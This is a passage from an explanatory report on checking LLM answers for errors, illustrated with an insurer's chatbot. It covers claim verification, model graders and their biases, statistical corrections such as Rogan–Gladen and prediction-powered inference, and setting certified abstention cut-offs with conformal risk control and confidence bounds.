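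| Redoing a calculation or checking a proof | Wrong arithmetic and invalid steps | A correct solution to the wrong problem | Little computing, but somebody must first formalise the problem |
| Asking a second model to grade | Many kinds of error, without a rule for each | Mistakes the second model shares | At least one more model call |

### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose the assistant tells a customer with a burst pipe, "Your policy covers the damage up to £20,000, you pay the first £250, and you have 30 days to send photographs." Two of these claims could be right and the third wrong. In claim-by-claim verification, a model splits the answer into statements, a program searches for evidence on each, and a model judges whether the evidence supports it. SAFE, FActScore and FacTool are well-known tools that work this way.

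The number of searches and model calls rises quickly with the length of the answer. A single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. Obeso and colleagues consider this too slow to check text as the model writes it. If the insurer's 10,000 daily answers contained five claims each, and every claim took two searches and one model call, checking them would take 100,000 searches and 50,000 model calls a day, not counting the calls that split the answers into claims.

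Bouchard and colleagues point out that searching the internet can also bring in false information. The check is more reliable when one trusted source holds the fact. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25%. A program fetches the central bank's latest figure, finds 5.00%, and flags the answer. The insurer's trusted source is its own policy database.

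Omissions are harder to catch. If the assistant says that a policy covers theft from a car but leaves out that the car must be locked, there is no false claim to look up. The insurer would need a list of the conditions that answers on each subject must mention.

### Comparing an answer with its source

When the assistant has already retrieved the right policy, the check can skip the search and test for entailment, meaning whether the statement must be true if the document is. A model reads both and classifies the statement as supported, contradicted or neither. If an answer gave a bicycle limit that the policy never mentions, the model would classify it as "neither".

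This check misses outdated or wrong documents. It can also pass an answer that merely mimics the wording of the prompt, a weakness Bouchard and colleagues describe. For example, if a customer writes, "My bike is covered up to £1,000, isn't it?" and the assistant agrees, a program that compares the answer with everything in the prompt will find support in the customer's own words. The insurer should therefore compare the answer with the policy text alone.

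### Running code and queries

Some answers depend on code that the model writes. For example, to tell a customer how much she has paid in premiums this year, the assistant might write a database query in SQL. Running the query shows whether it works. A query that only reads data is safe to run, but a command that opens a claim has to run on a copy of the system first.

A query that runs may still answer the wrong question. For example, a query that doesn't subtract refunds still gives the right total for every customer who never had a refund. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured how often test data fails to reveal such mistakes. They made small changes to correct queries, such as dropping a condition or reversing a comparison, and kept the 832 changed queries that gave a different result from the original on at least one of many databases. On the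 single database that comes with the benchmark, 7% of these gave the same result as the original.

### Checking calculations and proofs

An ordinary program can calculate an insurance payout almost instantly and compare it with the assistant's figure, provided somebody has specified the right order for applying the excess and the limit. For mathematics, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. An invalid step is very unlikely to pass, but the program doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one the user wanted to prove.

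Most written reasoning has no formal version, so a model has to judge it step by step. In *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) use a school problem as an example. Seth is twice as old as Brooke, and in two years their ages will add up to 28. The model's solution has five steps and goes wrong in the third, so the last three count as incorrect. To estimate whether a solution is right up to a given step, they multiply the estimated probabilities for the individual steps. Five steps with a probability of 0.95 each give only 0.77, so a long solution can be risky even when no single step looks doubtful.

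### Asking a second model to grade

A second model can grade answers that no written rule covers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the basic form as a function that takes a response and some context and returns a verdict. A grader given the current policy and the list of permitted subjects can detect an old flood limit or a forbidden tax answer, but one given only the question and the answer has to rely on what it learned in training.

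The package from Bouchard and colleagues can score an answer on several scales, from right or wrong to any number between 0 and 1. It can also have several models score the answer and take the average, minimum or median of their scores.

Asking a model to check its own work is easier to set up but less reliable for long answers. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia questions but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and additional training for the task helped slightly.

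The scores also depend on which model does the grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scores for single answers are likely to fluctuate more than comparisons between two answers when the grader model changes. Upgrading the insurer's grader could therefore lower the measured error rate even if the assistant hasn't improved.

### The same graders supply the labels

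An operator needs answers labelled right or wrong to train a detector, choose its cut-off or measure how many errors it misses. People can rarely label tens of thousands of answers, so model graders do much of the labelling. Their mistakes affect every figure calculated from those labels. For example, if a detector flags a real error that the grader overlooked, the evaluation counts the flag as a false alarm.

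Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on labels from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. In one of their two main audits of those labels, a person checked 50 randomly chosen phrases without seeing the model's labels and agreed with the model on 84% of them. With so few phrases, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The audit also covered only phrases the model had picked out, so it couldn't reveal errors the model had missed.

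The second audit used facts from Wikipedia that a model had rephrased as conversation. A model then inserted errors such as wrong dates, producing 100 texts with 904 known errors. The labelling system found 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%. It missed an error only when it failed to pick out the phrase containing it for labelling. It also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as wrong.

As a further test, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, labeled 224 answers, and the probes' AUROC changed by only about 0.01. This suggests that the choice between those two models matters little, but both come from Anthropic and may make some of the same mistakes.

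Human labels can also be scarcer than a paper's headline figures suggest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges that humans scored 15 of the 54 items in its test suite, and that a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. Its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model's labels.

### Correcting an error rate for the grader's mistakes

If an operator knows how often a grader errs in each direction, it can correct the overall error rate. The method comes from medical screening, where it is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. Let μ be the true error rate, r the share of real errors that the grader catches, and f the share of correct items that it marks as wrong. The share p that it marks as wrong is then:

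p = rμ + f(1 − μ)

Solving for μ gives:

μ = (p − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a grader with the rates from Obeso and colleagues' second audit marks 20% of items as wrong. The corrected error rate is (0.20 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158), or about 6.5%. Roughly three-quarters of the items it marks as wrong are correct.

The raw figure is too high because correct items greatly outnumber wrong ones, so the grader has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss an error. Lee and colleagues show that the bias reverses when errors are common enough, which for this grader means a true error rate above about 45%. If the insurer cut its true error rate from 6% to its target of 2%, the share marked as wrong would fall only from 19.7% to 17.1%, and a manager looking at the raw figures might conclude that little had changed.

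The correction assumes that the grader marks real errors as wrong more often than it marks correct items as wrong. It also assumes that the labels used to measure r and f are right and that there are enough of them, because small differences in these rates matter. If f were 14% instead of 15.8%, the corrected rate would be 9.0%, and if f were 18%, it would be 3.2%.

The grader's two rates must also be the same on the new material as in the audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction in a study of peer reviews, states this assumption. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of review items as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The correction assumed that the same rates held for all 65,704 pairs.

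This assumption is doubtful for Obeso and colleagues' rates. They warn that errors inserted into material from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than those a model makes naturally. If the grader caught only 60% of natural errors, the corrected rate would be 9.5% instead of 6.5%. The two rates also cover different sets of phrases, because the recall includes errors in phrases that the labelling system never picked out, while the false-alarm rate covers only phrases that it did. If the 20% refers to picked-out phrases alone, the audit's recall for them is 100%, and the corrected rate is 5.0%.

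Correcting one model's scores with a grader's error rates measured on another model's answers can make the scores less accurate than the raw grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small open models on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

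The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The difference r − f, called Youden's J, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model, with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when J is low. The insurer would have to audit its grader again whenever it changed the model behind its assistant.

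### Combining a few human grades with many machine grades

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the average directly, without estimating r and f. People grade a random sample, the model grades the same sample, and the average difference between them shows how far the model's grades are off. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula, which in terms of error rates is:

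μ̂ = p − (1/m) × Σ (gᵢ − yᵢ)

Here p is the share of responses in a large set that the model marks as wrong, and m is the number of responses that people also graded. For each of those m responses, g is 1 if the model marked it as wrong and y is 1 if a person did.

Suppose the insurer runs a model grader on the 1,000 responses in which claims handlers found 60 errors. The grader marks 66 responses as wrong, 57 of them real errors and 9 good answers, so it overstates the error rate by 0.6 percentage points. It then marks 7.0% of another 10,000 responses as wrong. Subtracting the 0.6 points gives a corrected estimate of 6.4%.

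Using the model narrows the margin of error to about ±0.8 percentage points by Chen and colleagues' variance formula, compared with ±1.5 for the claims handlers' sample alone. Without the model, the claims handlers would have to grade about 3,000 responses to get the same precision.

A poor grader removes this benefit. With a recall of 80.6% and a false-alarm rate of 15.8%, the margin would be about ±2.5 points, so the insurer would do better to ignore the machine grades. A refined version called PPI++, which gives the machine grades less weight when they are less informative, would reduce the margin to about ±1.4 points, hardly better than the human sample alone. Graders can be especially weak on matters of judgement. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people only 68% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was better.

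Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Lee and colleagues object that PPI can be biased if the human-graded sample differs from the responses under evaluation. The Rogan–Gladen estimator remains valid in that case, but only if the grader's two rates stay the same, and Fiedler's results show that they may not. Having claims handlers grade a fresh random sample each month and using PPI++ is safer for the insurer than relying on old rates.

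### When the grader makes the same mistakes as the model

Adding more graders helps only if they err on different answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of nine model graders were correlated. The average correlation between pairs was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

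Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between models. A grader will mark another model's false answer as correct if it would give the same answer itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. Using a different type of grader may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors, so passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

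Suppose the insurer's grader also learned the old flood limit and doesn't have the current policy. It marks the assistant's wrong answers as correct, and a probe trained on those labels learns to give them a low score. Looking for contradictions won't reveal the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses contradictions that models share to calculate a lower bound on their shared error without labels, but it notes that a consistent shared error produces no contradiction.

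A random sample graded by people includes such errors, so PPI can correct the overall rate, but it can't identify which of the other answers are wrong. To find those, the grader needs evidence that the assistant either misread or didn't use, such as the current policy wording.

### How the choice of labels changed a certified risk

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of using imperfect labels to set a system's cut-off. They used 508 questions about 19 databases and four Qwen-based SQL models with 14 or 32 billion parameters. For each question, a model wrote 50 queries, and a program grouped those that returned the same result. The system answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the usable queries as its confidence.

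The researchers used half the questions to choose a cut-off with conformal risk control, a statistical method that keeps an expected error rate below a stated limit. They set the limit at 10%, so at most one question in ten should receive a wrong answer. This requirement is looser than the insurer's because questions on which the system abstains still count in the total. The researchers then measured the error rate on the other half, and repeated the procedure for 200 random splits.

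The usual labels come from running the model's query and a reference query on one database and comparing the results. A stricter test suite required the two queries to agree on dozens of databases with the same structure. With labels from this suite, the measured risk of the same systems at the same cut-offs was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher.

The stricter labels were not simply the correct ones. Two SQL experts judged 1,028 answers from two of the models without seeing either set of labels, and agreed with each other on right or wrong in 97.9% of cases. For one run of each model, the share of questions with a wrong delivered answer was:

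| Who or what judged the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The single database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| The stricter test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| The two experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

Both systems met the promised 10% according to the first set of labels, but the experts judged that neither came close. The test suite was too lenient on one model and too strict on the other.

The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers the suite had accepted, and only about 37% of those it had marked as wrong. One reason for the disagreement is that some reference queries were faulty. For a question about a student named Timmothy Ward, the reference query searched for the name in lower case and found nothing, while the model's query returned his phone number. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions had a faulty reference query.

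They analysed the experts' figures for the certified risk after the fact, on two models and one benchmark, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. The direction is more certain, because under all nine ways of handling the questions the two experts left open or disagreed on, the systems' risk was 6 to 12 percentage points higher than the single database had indicated.

The labels also affected which detector looked best. When the test suite supplied the labels, a confidence score based on groups from the suite beat one based on groups from the single database by 0.083 in AUROC for XiYan-32B and 0.092 for Kwai-32B. With the experts' labels, the lead was 0.070 for Kwai-32B but only 0.015 for XiYan-32B, which could be chance. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing such a score with labels from a different source than its groups.

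A similar problem could arise with semantic entropy if one model both groups the answers by meaning and grades them. This gives the insurer a good reason to choose its cut-off using the 1,000 responses that claims handlers graded, even though a model could label ten times as many.

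## Measuring a detector and setting its cut-off

The insurer has 1,000 responses that claims handlers have graded, and a detector that gives each one a score. Before choosing a cut-off, the insurer needs to know the detector's recall, false-alarm rate and precision at each possible setting. Recall is the share of wrong responses that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right responses that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are wrong, and it matters most to the staff who read them.

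### How the base error rate changes the result

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the errors and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 160 of the 200 wrong answers, but also 980 of the 9,800 right ones. Only 160 of the 1,140 flags are correct, a precision of 14%, so staff have to read about seven flagged answers to find one error.

The same detector gives very different results at other base error rates:

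| Base error rate | Flags per 10,000 answers | Precision | Errors among delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,140 | 14% | 0.45% |
| 6% | 1,420 | 34% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 3,100 | 77% | 8.7% |

A manager who looks only at precision would think the detector nearly useless at a 2% error rate and good at 30%, but customers get the better result at 2%. In that case, 40 of the 8,860 delivered answers are wrong, an error rate less than a quarter of the original. At 30%, about one delivered answer in eleven is still wrong.

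At the insurer's base error rate of 6%, this detector would meet the 2% target but also hold up 940 good answers a day.

### Why a good AUROC is not enough

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones, so it doesn't depend on the base error rate. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but AUROC alone isn't enough to work out the error rate among delivered answers.

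Another problem is that AUROC covers every possible cut-off, while an operator uses only one. Suppose the insurer could use either of two invented detectors on its 10,000 daily answers, 600 of them wrong. Detector A scores 540 of the wrong answers above every right answer and the other 60 below every right answer. Detector B scores every wrong answer above 90% of the right answers and below the remaining 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90.

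| Highest error rate allowed among delivered answers | Detector A can deliver | Detector B can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% of answers | 86% of answers |
| 0.5% | None | 85% of answers |

Detector A is better for the insurer's target. It is useless for a stricter one because its 60 confident errors are the first answers it lets through. Phillips and colleagues saw the same problem with entropy scores. They call the lowest error rate that such a detector can reach without withholding almost every answer the risk floor.

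Even if a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right, it may not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) describes a model that is wrong 10% of the time and has the same confidence in every answer. If that confidence is 90%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but at any cut-off the system delivers either every answer, with 10% of them wrong, or no answers.

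### Risk–coverage curves and target calibration error

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines two more useful quantities for any system that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of requests that receive a delivered answer. Selective risk is the average loss among delivered answers, which is their error rate if every answer counts as either right or wrong.

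To draw a risk–coverage curve, a program sorts the graded answers by detector score, lowest first. It then raises the cut-off one answer at a time and plots the selective risk against the coverage. If the insurer's system delivers 900 of the 1,000 graded answers at a cut-off of 0.7, and 18 of those are wrong, the curve passes through the point at 90% coverage and 2% risk. An operator can use the curve to see how many more answers the system would withhold under a stricter risk target.

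Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it. Phillips and colleagues subtract the area for a perfect detector, which would withhold every wrong answer before any right one. The remainder measures only how badly the detector ranks the answers. Like AUROC, though, it includes parts of the curve that the operator will never use.

Target calibration error (TCE) measures whether a system keeps to the error rates it was set for. Phillips and colleagues choose a cut-off for each of many targets α, measure the selective risk R(α) on new questions, and average the gaps:

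TCE = average of |R(α) − α|

If targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produce actual error rates of 8%, 11% and 14%, the gaps are 3, 1 and 1 percentage points, and the TCE is about 1.7 points. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so an error rate of 7% against a target of 10% counts the same as one of 13%. The insurer would be happy with 7%, so it should also look at the signed gap at its own target.

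### From costs to a promised error rate

El-Yaniv and Wiener trace the idea of withholding doubtful answers to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970, which assumed that the probabilities in the problem were fully known. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based approach, in which a system minimises its expected loss from errors and refusals. If passing a question to a clerk costs the insurer £5 and a wrong answer costs £100, the system should withhold any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

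This rule needs the two costs and an accurate error probability for every answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, object that meaningful costs are often hard to determine, as with an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proposed specifying an error rate instead, such as 2%, and seeking the highest coverage that meets it. They also examined a target of zero errors in problems where a perfect rule exists. If the number of candidate rules is finite, a system with enough training examples can guarantee zero errors and still answer most inputs. But for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, they found cases where a system can guarantee zero errors only by answering nothing, so a target of zero is usually a poor choice.

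The opposite problem is to fix the coverage and minimise the risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this the bounded-abstention model, and calls the version with a fixed risk the bounded-improvement model. If the insurer had staff to read only 1,000 flagged answers a day, it could set the cut-off so that 10% of scores exceed it. It could do that without graded answers, but would need them to find out the resulting error rate.

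Geifman and El-Yaniv showed that a fixed error target can work well for neural networks. Their image classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of a standard set of small photographs, close to the insurer's 6%. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose a cut-off for a 2% error target, with only a 0.1% chance that the error rate would exceed it. On another 5,000 images, the classifier answered 85% of the time, and 1.5% of its answers were wrong. With a 1% target, it answered 79% of the time.

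### Choosing the cut-off step by step

The simplest method, which Phillips and colleagues used in their experiments, is to take the loosest cut-off at which the observed error rate is no higher than the target. But if the observed rate in a sample is exactly 2%, the true rate is about as likely to be above 2% as below it. Picking the loosest cut-off that appears to pass makes the true rate more likely to exceed the target, because it favours cut-offs that passed by luck.

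A safer procedure replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound, a value that the true rate will exceed only with a small probability δ. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a general version of it, and Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies it to language models:

1. Choose the tolerated error rate α, the failure probability δ and a list of cut-offs before looking at any grades.
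2. Compute a detector score for every answer in the calibration set, and have graders label each answer right or wrong.
3. Start with the strictest cut-off. Count how many calibration answers it would deliver and how many of those are wrong.
4. Compute the upper confidence bound on the selective risk. If the bound is no higher than α, the cut-off passes, and the next one to test is slightly looser.
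5. Stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed. If none passed, the system can't promise this error rate with this detector and these data.

For the bound, Kotte uses a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality:

U = k/n + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of calibration answers delivered and k is the number of errors among them. With α = 10% and δ = 0.1, a cut-off that delivers 400 answers, 12 of them wrong, has an observed error rate of 3%, a margin of 6.1 percentage points and a bound of 9.1%, so it passes. A cut-off that delivers 100 answers, 3 of them wrong, has the same observed error rate, but its margin is 12.2 points and its bound is 15.2%, so it fails.

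With this formula and a 10% target, a cut-off that delivers fewer than 150 calibration answers fails even if they are all right. If the procedure started with the cut-off that delivers 100 answers, it would stop there and never test the one that delivers 400. The operator should therefore start with a cut-off that delivers enough answers. This doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the choice depends only on the scores and not on the grades.

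### Why the procedure has to stop

Suppose the list contains 200 cut-offs, and some of them have a true error rate above 10%. Call the strictest of these the first bad cut-off. The procedure must approve this one before it can test any looser cut-off, so it can't approve any bad cut-off without approving this one. The chance that the first bad cut-off passes its test is at most δ, so the chance of approving any bad cut-off is also at most δ. This holds even if the error rate sometimes falls as the cut-off gets looser.

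Testing all 200 cut-offs and keeping the loosest one that passes makes it more likely that a bad cut-off passes by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide δ by the number of tests. With δ/200, the bound for 12 errors in 400 answers rises from 9.1% to 13.2%, and the cut-off fails. Stopping at the first failure avoids the need to divide δ by 200, but one unlucky result early on can end the search too soon. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points and divide δ by the number of them.

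This rule is easy to break. Kotte reports that an earlier version of the software searched all the cut-offs without stopping, and that the published results come from a corrected version. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves its guarantee with δ divided by the number of cut-offs, but its pseudocode uses the full δ for every cut-off and continues after a failure, which the proof doesn't cover.

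Choosing the target afterwards causes a similar problem. Dhillon and colleagues describe a user who sets a tolerance of 10%, notices that the same answers would have passed at 1%, and then wants to claim 1%. Ordinary guarantees no longer hold after this change. Dhillon and colleagues offer a different kind of score that allows it, but with a weaker guarantee, which limits the average ratio of the error (counted as 1 or 0) to the chosen tolerance.

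If the insurer tries five detectors on its 1,000 graded responses and keeps whichever one passes, it has five chances to get a pass by luck. To avoid this, it could choose the detector using half of the responses and set the cut-off using the other half, or test each detector with δ/5.

### Tighter bounds and how many graded answers they need

Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss between 0 and 1, so it makes no use of the fact that each answer is simply right or wrong. For such labels, an exact bound is available, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n answers would occur with a probability of exactly δ:

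Σ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that no bound of this kind can be tighter, and that Hoeffding's is only an approximation to it. Dong and Shinnou compare it with a version of Hoeffding's bound that uses ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ), which is enough when only the upper limit matters. At δ = 0.1, the three formulas give:

| Errors among delivered calibration answers | Hoeffding with ln(2/δ) | Hoeffding with ln(1/δ) | Exact binomial |
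|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 15.2% | 13.7% | 6.6% |
| 12 of 400 | 9.1% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| 12 of 900 | 5.4% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

With the exact bound, 3 errors in 100 answers easily pass a 10% target. The choice of bound matters even more for strict targets. To certify a 2% target, the insurer would need at least 3,745 error-free delivered calibration answers with Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound, but only 114 with the exact bound.

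Suppose the insurer's cut-off delivers 900 of its 1,000 graded responses. To pass with the exact bound, at most 12 of the 900 may be wrong, an observed error rate of 1.3%. The detector must therefore catch 48 of the 60 errors. Catching 42 would bring the observed rate down to 2%, but the other six are needed because the insurer has only 1,000 grades. If the insurer tested five detectors at δ/5 each, the limit would fall from 12 errors to 9.

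Dong and Shinnou tested both bounds on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used semantic entropy from ten samples as the detector score and repeated the calibration on 100 random splits of each question set. On trivia questions with a 5% target, Hoeffding's bound gave no usable cut-off in any split for six of the seven models. The exact bound gave one in every split for four models and in 96 splits for a fifth. The gain was smaller where both bounds worked. With a 10% target, Qwen2.5-3B answered 52% of the questions under the exact bound and 38% under Hoeffding's.

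Their results also suggest that a certificate may be unreliable when calibration rarely succeeds. On a set of common-sense questions with a 5% target, the exact bound gave a cut-off for the model Vicuna-13B in only 14 of the 100 splits. In those 14, the error rate on the test questions averaged 5.5%, above the target. The missing stop rule may have contributed, but a correct procedure can have the same problem. The guarantee is that there is at most a 10% chance that a calibration passes and gives a cut-off whose true error rate is above the target. If only 14% of calibrations pass, most of those could have bad cut-offs without breaking the guarantee. An operator who gets a pass only after many failed attempts should be suspicious of it.

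### The share of answers that any detector must withhold

An operator can find out whether a target is realistic before choosing a detector. Let c be the coverage, μ the base error rate and α the highest error rate allowed among delivered answers. Delivered answers contribute at most αc to the overall error rate. Withheld answers contribute at most 1 − c, which happens if every one of them is wrong. Therefore:

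μ ≤ αc + (1 − c)

Rearranging gives the smallest share of answers that the system must withhold:

1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In Kotte's example, Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, had a base error rate of 24% when extracting names from news articles. Reducing the error rate among released outputs to 10% requires withholding at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of all outputs, however good the detector is. The 3-billion-parameter version had a base error rate of 42% and would require withholding at least 35.6%.

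To meet its target, the insurer must withhold at least 0.04/0.98, or 4.1%, of its answers, which is 408 a day. Its base error rate is only an estimate, and the range from 4.5% to 7.5% puts this minimum between 2.6% and 5.6%. A cut-off that flags 1,000 answers a day withholds about 590 more than the minimum, entirely because the detector sorts the answers imperfectly. A better detector could reduce that excess, but only a more accurate assistant or a looser target could lower the minimum.

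Only a perfect detector reaches the minimum. If the scores were unrelated to whether answers were right, every cut-off would leave an error rate of 6%, and the insurer could meet its target only by delivering no answers.

### How often Kotte could certify a target

Kotte tried the procedure on 716 combinations of six open models (3 to 72 billion parameters), eight data sets, six detector scores and four error targets (5%, 10%, 15% and 20%). The tasks were extracting names from text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and filling in JSON records. In the name and record tasks, the loss could be a fraction, so the procedure limited the average loss instead of the share of wrong answers. Kotte calibrated on 60% of each data set and tested on the rest, with δ = 0.1.

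Hoeffding's bound certified a cut-off in only 51 of the 716 cases (7%). Kotte compared it with three tighter methods. The first, the empirical Bernstein bound, uses the variance of the losses, which is small when nearly all answers are right. The second, e-CRC, treats certification as a betting game. The stake starts at 1, grows with each right answer and shrinks with each wrong one, and a cut-off passes if the stake reaches 10. If the true error rate is above α, the odds are against the bettor, so the stake has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10. With a 10% target and no errors, a cut-off passes after 49 answers, compared with 150 for Hoeffding's bound. The third, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, combines two inequalities and is always at least as good as Hoeffding's. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend it for losses between 0 and 1.

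| Method | Certified, of 716 | Of the 88 cases with low variance | Of the 628 other cases | Exceeded the target on test data, over five splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 47 | 4 | 1 of 261 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 65 | 7 | 1 of 361 |
| e-CRC (betting) | 80 | 72 | 8 | 1 of 409 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 94 | Not reported | Not reported | 6 of 479 |

Tighter bounds therefore helped mostly on tasks that were already easy. In the higher-variance cases, the betting method raised the number of certificates only from 4 to 8, mostly because the base error rates were high. They averaged 46% for names, 62% for factual questions and 42% for multiple-choice questions, so a 10% target would require withholding at least 36% to 58% of the answers.

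The results also show that AUROC alone is a poor guide to whether a system can be certified. Agreement between repeated answers had an average AUROC of 0.816 on trivia questions, and a score based on token probabilities had 0.818 on the JSON records, but the base error rate was 44% for trivia and 3% for the records. With a 10% target, Kotte could certify almost nothing on factual questions, while most of the JSON systems passed without withholding any output. Combining several scores raised the AUROC slightly, but every case certified this way could also be certified with a single score.

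Where all three main methods succeeded, the share of answers withheld differed only slightly by method, averaging 7.6% with Hoeffding's bound and 6.2% with the betting method. The betting method's advantage was larger when graded answers were scarce. With only 10% of the data for calibration, it certified 4.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for Hoeffding's bound.

At looser targets, the ranking of the methods can change. With a 30% target, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 cases, the betting method 41 and the Bernstein bound 35. The Bernstein formula includes an extra term for small samples, and at these targets that term can loosen the bound more than using the variance tightens it.

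Kotte also tested cut-offs set on the calibration data without a confidence bound. With a 10% target, they exceeded it in 7.5% to 12.5% of cases, even though they withheld about 85% of answers. The certified systems withheld only 7.5% and never exceeded the target in that comparison. The comparison overstates their advantage because it leaves out every case that failed to get a certificate, mostly hard ones.

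The low success rate shouldn't discourage the insurer too much. The insurer's base error rate of 6% is much closer to that of the JSON records than to the others, and the exact binomial bound suits its right-or-wrong labels. But none of Kotte's systems had to meet a target as strict as 2%.

### What a stated error rate promises

A guarantee of "at most 2% errors" can mean different things, depending partly on whether it holds on average or with high probability. Many average guarantees come from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the rank of a new score among calibration scores. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to control how often a model answers. With 99 calibration scores and a desired coverage of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th-smallest score. If the next question comes from the same source, its score is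 equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off.

Conformal risk control extends this idea from ranks to an expected loss. Both guarantees are averages over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. If 100 insurers each calibrated on their own random sample of 1,000 graded responses, their error rates could average 2% even if half of them had a rate of 1% and the other half 3%.

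A high-probability guarantee, such as the one from the step-by-step procedure, limits how many of the 100 insurers choose a cut-off with a true error rate above the 2% target. With δ = 0.1, at most 10 would do so on average. The guarantee doesn't limit how far above 2% their error rates can be. An insurer that drew an unlucky sample also uses the same bad cut-off every day until it calibrates again, so δ = 0.1 doesn't mean one bad day in ten.

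The percentage can also refer either to all questions or only to delivered answers. Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions and answers 5,000, 200 of them wrongly. The joint probability that it answers and is wrong is 2%, but the error rate among delivered answers is 4%. Liu and colleagues certified the joint probability, the looser of the two, in their database experiments. Xu and colleagues argue that the rate among delivered answers is more useful, since everyone can see whether the system has answered. The insurer's α is a limit on this rate.

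The two differences are independent. Kotte's guarantee holds with high probability and covers only delivered answers. Xu and colleagues also focus on delivered answers, but their formula does not allow for an unlucky calibration set. Suppose the insurer's cut-off delivered 900 of the 1,000 graded responses, and 18 of those were wrong. The formula would put the error rate at no more than about 2.1%, almost the same as the observed 2%. The exact binomial bound at δ = 0.1 would be 2.7%, which is the figure an insurer should use if it wants to rely on a single calibration.

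The rate stated in any of these guarantees may not hold if the graders' labels are wrong or future questions don't resemble the calibration set.

### Individual answers and groups of customers

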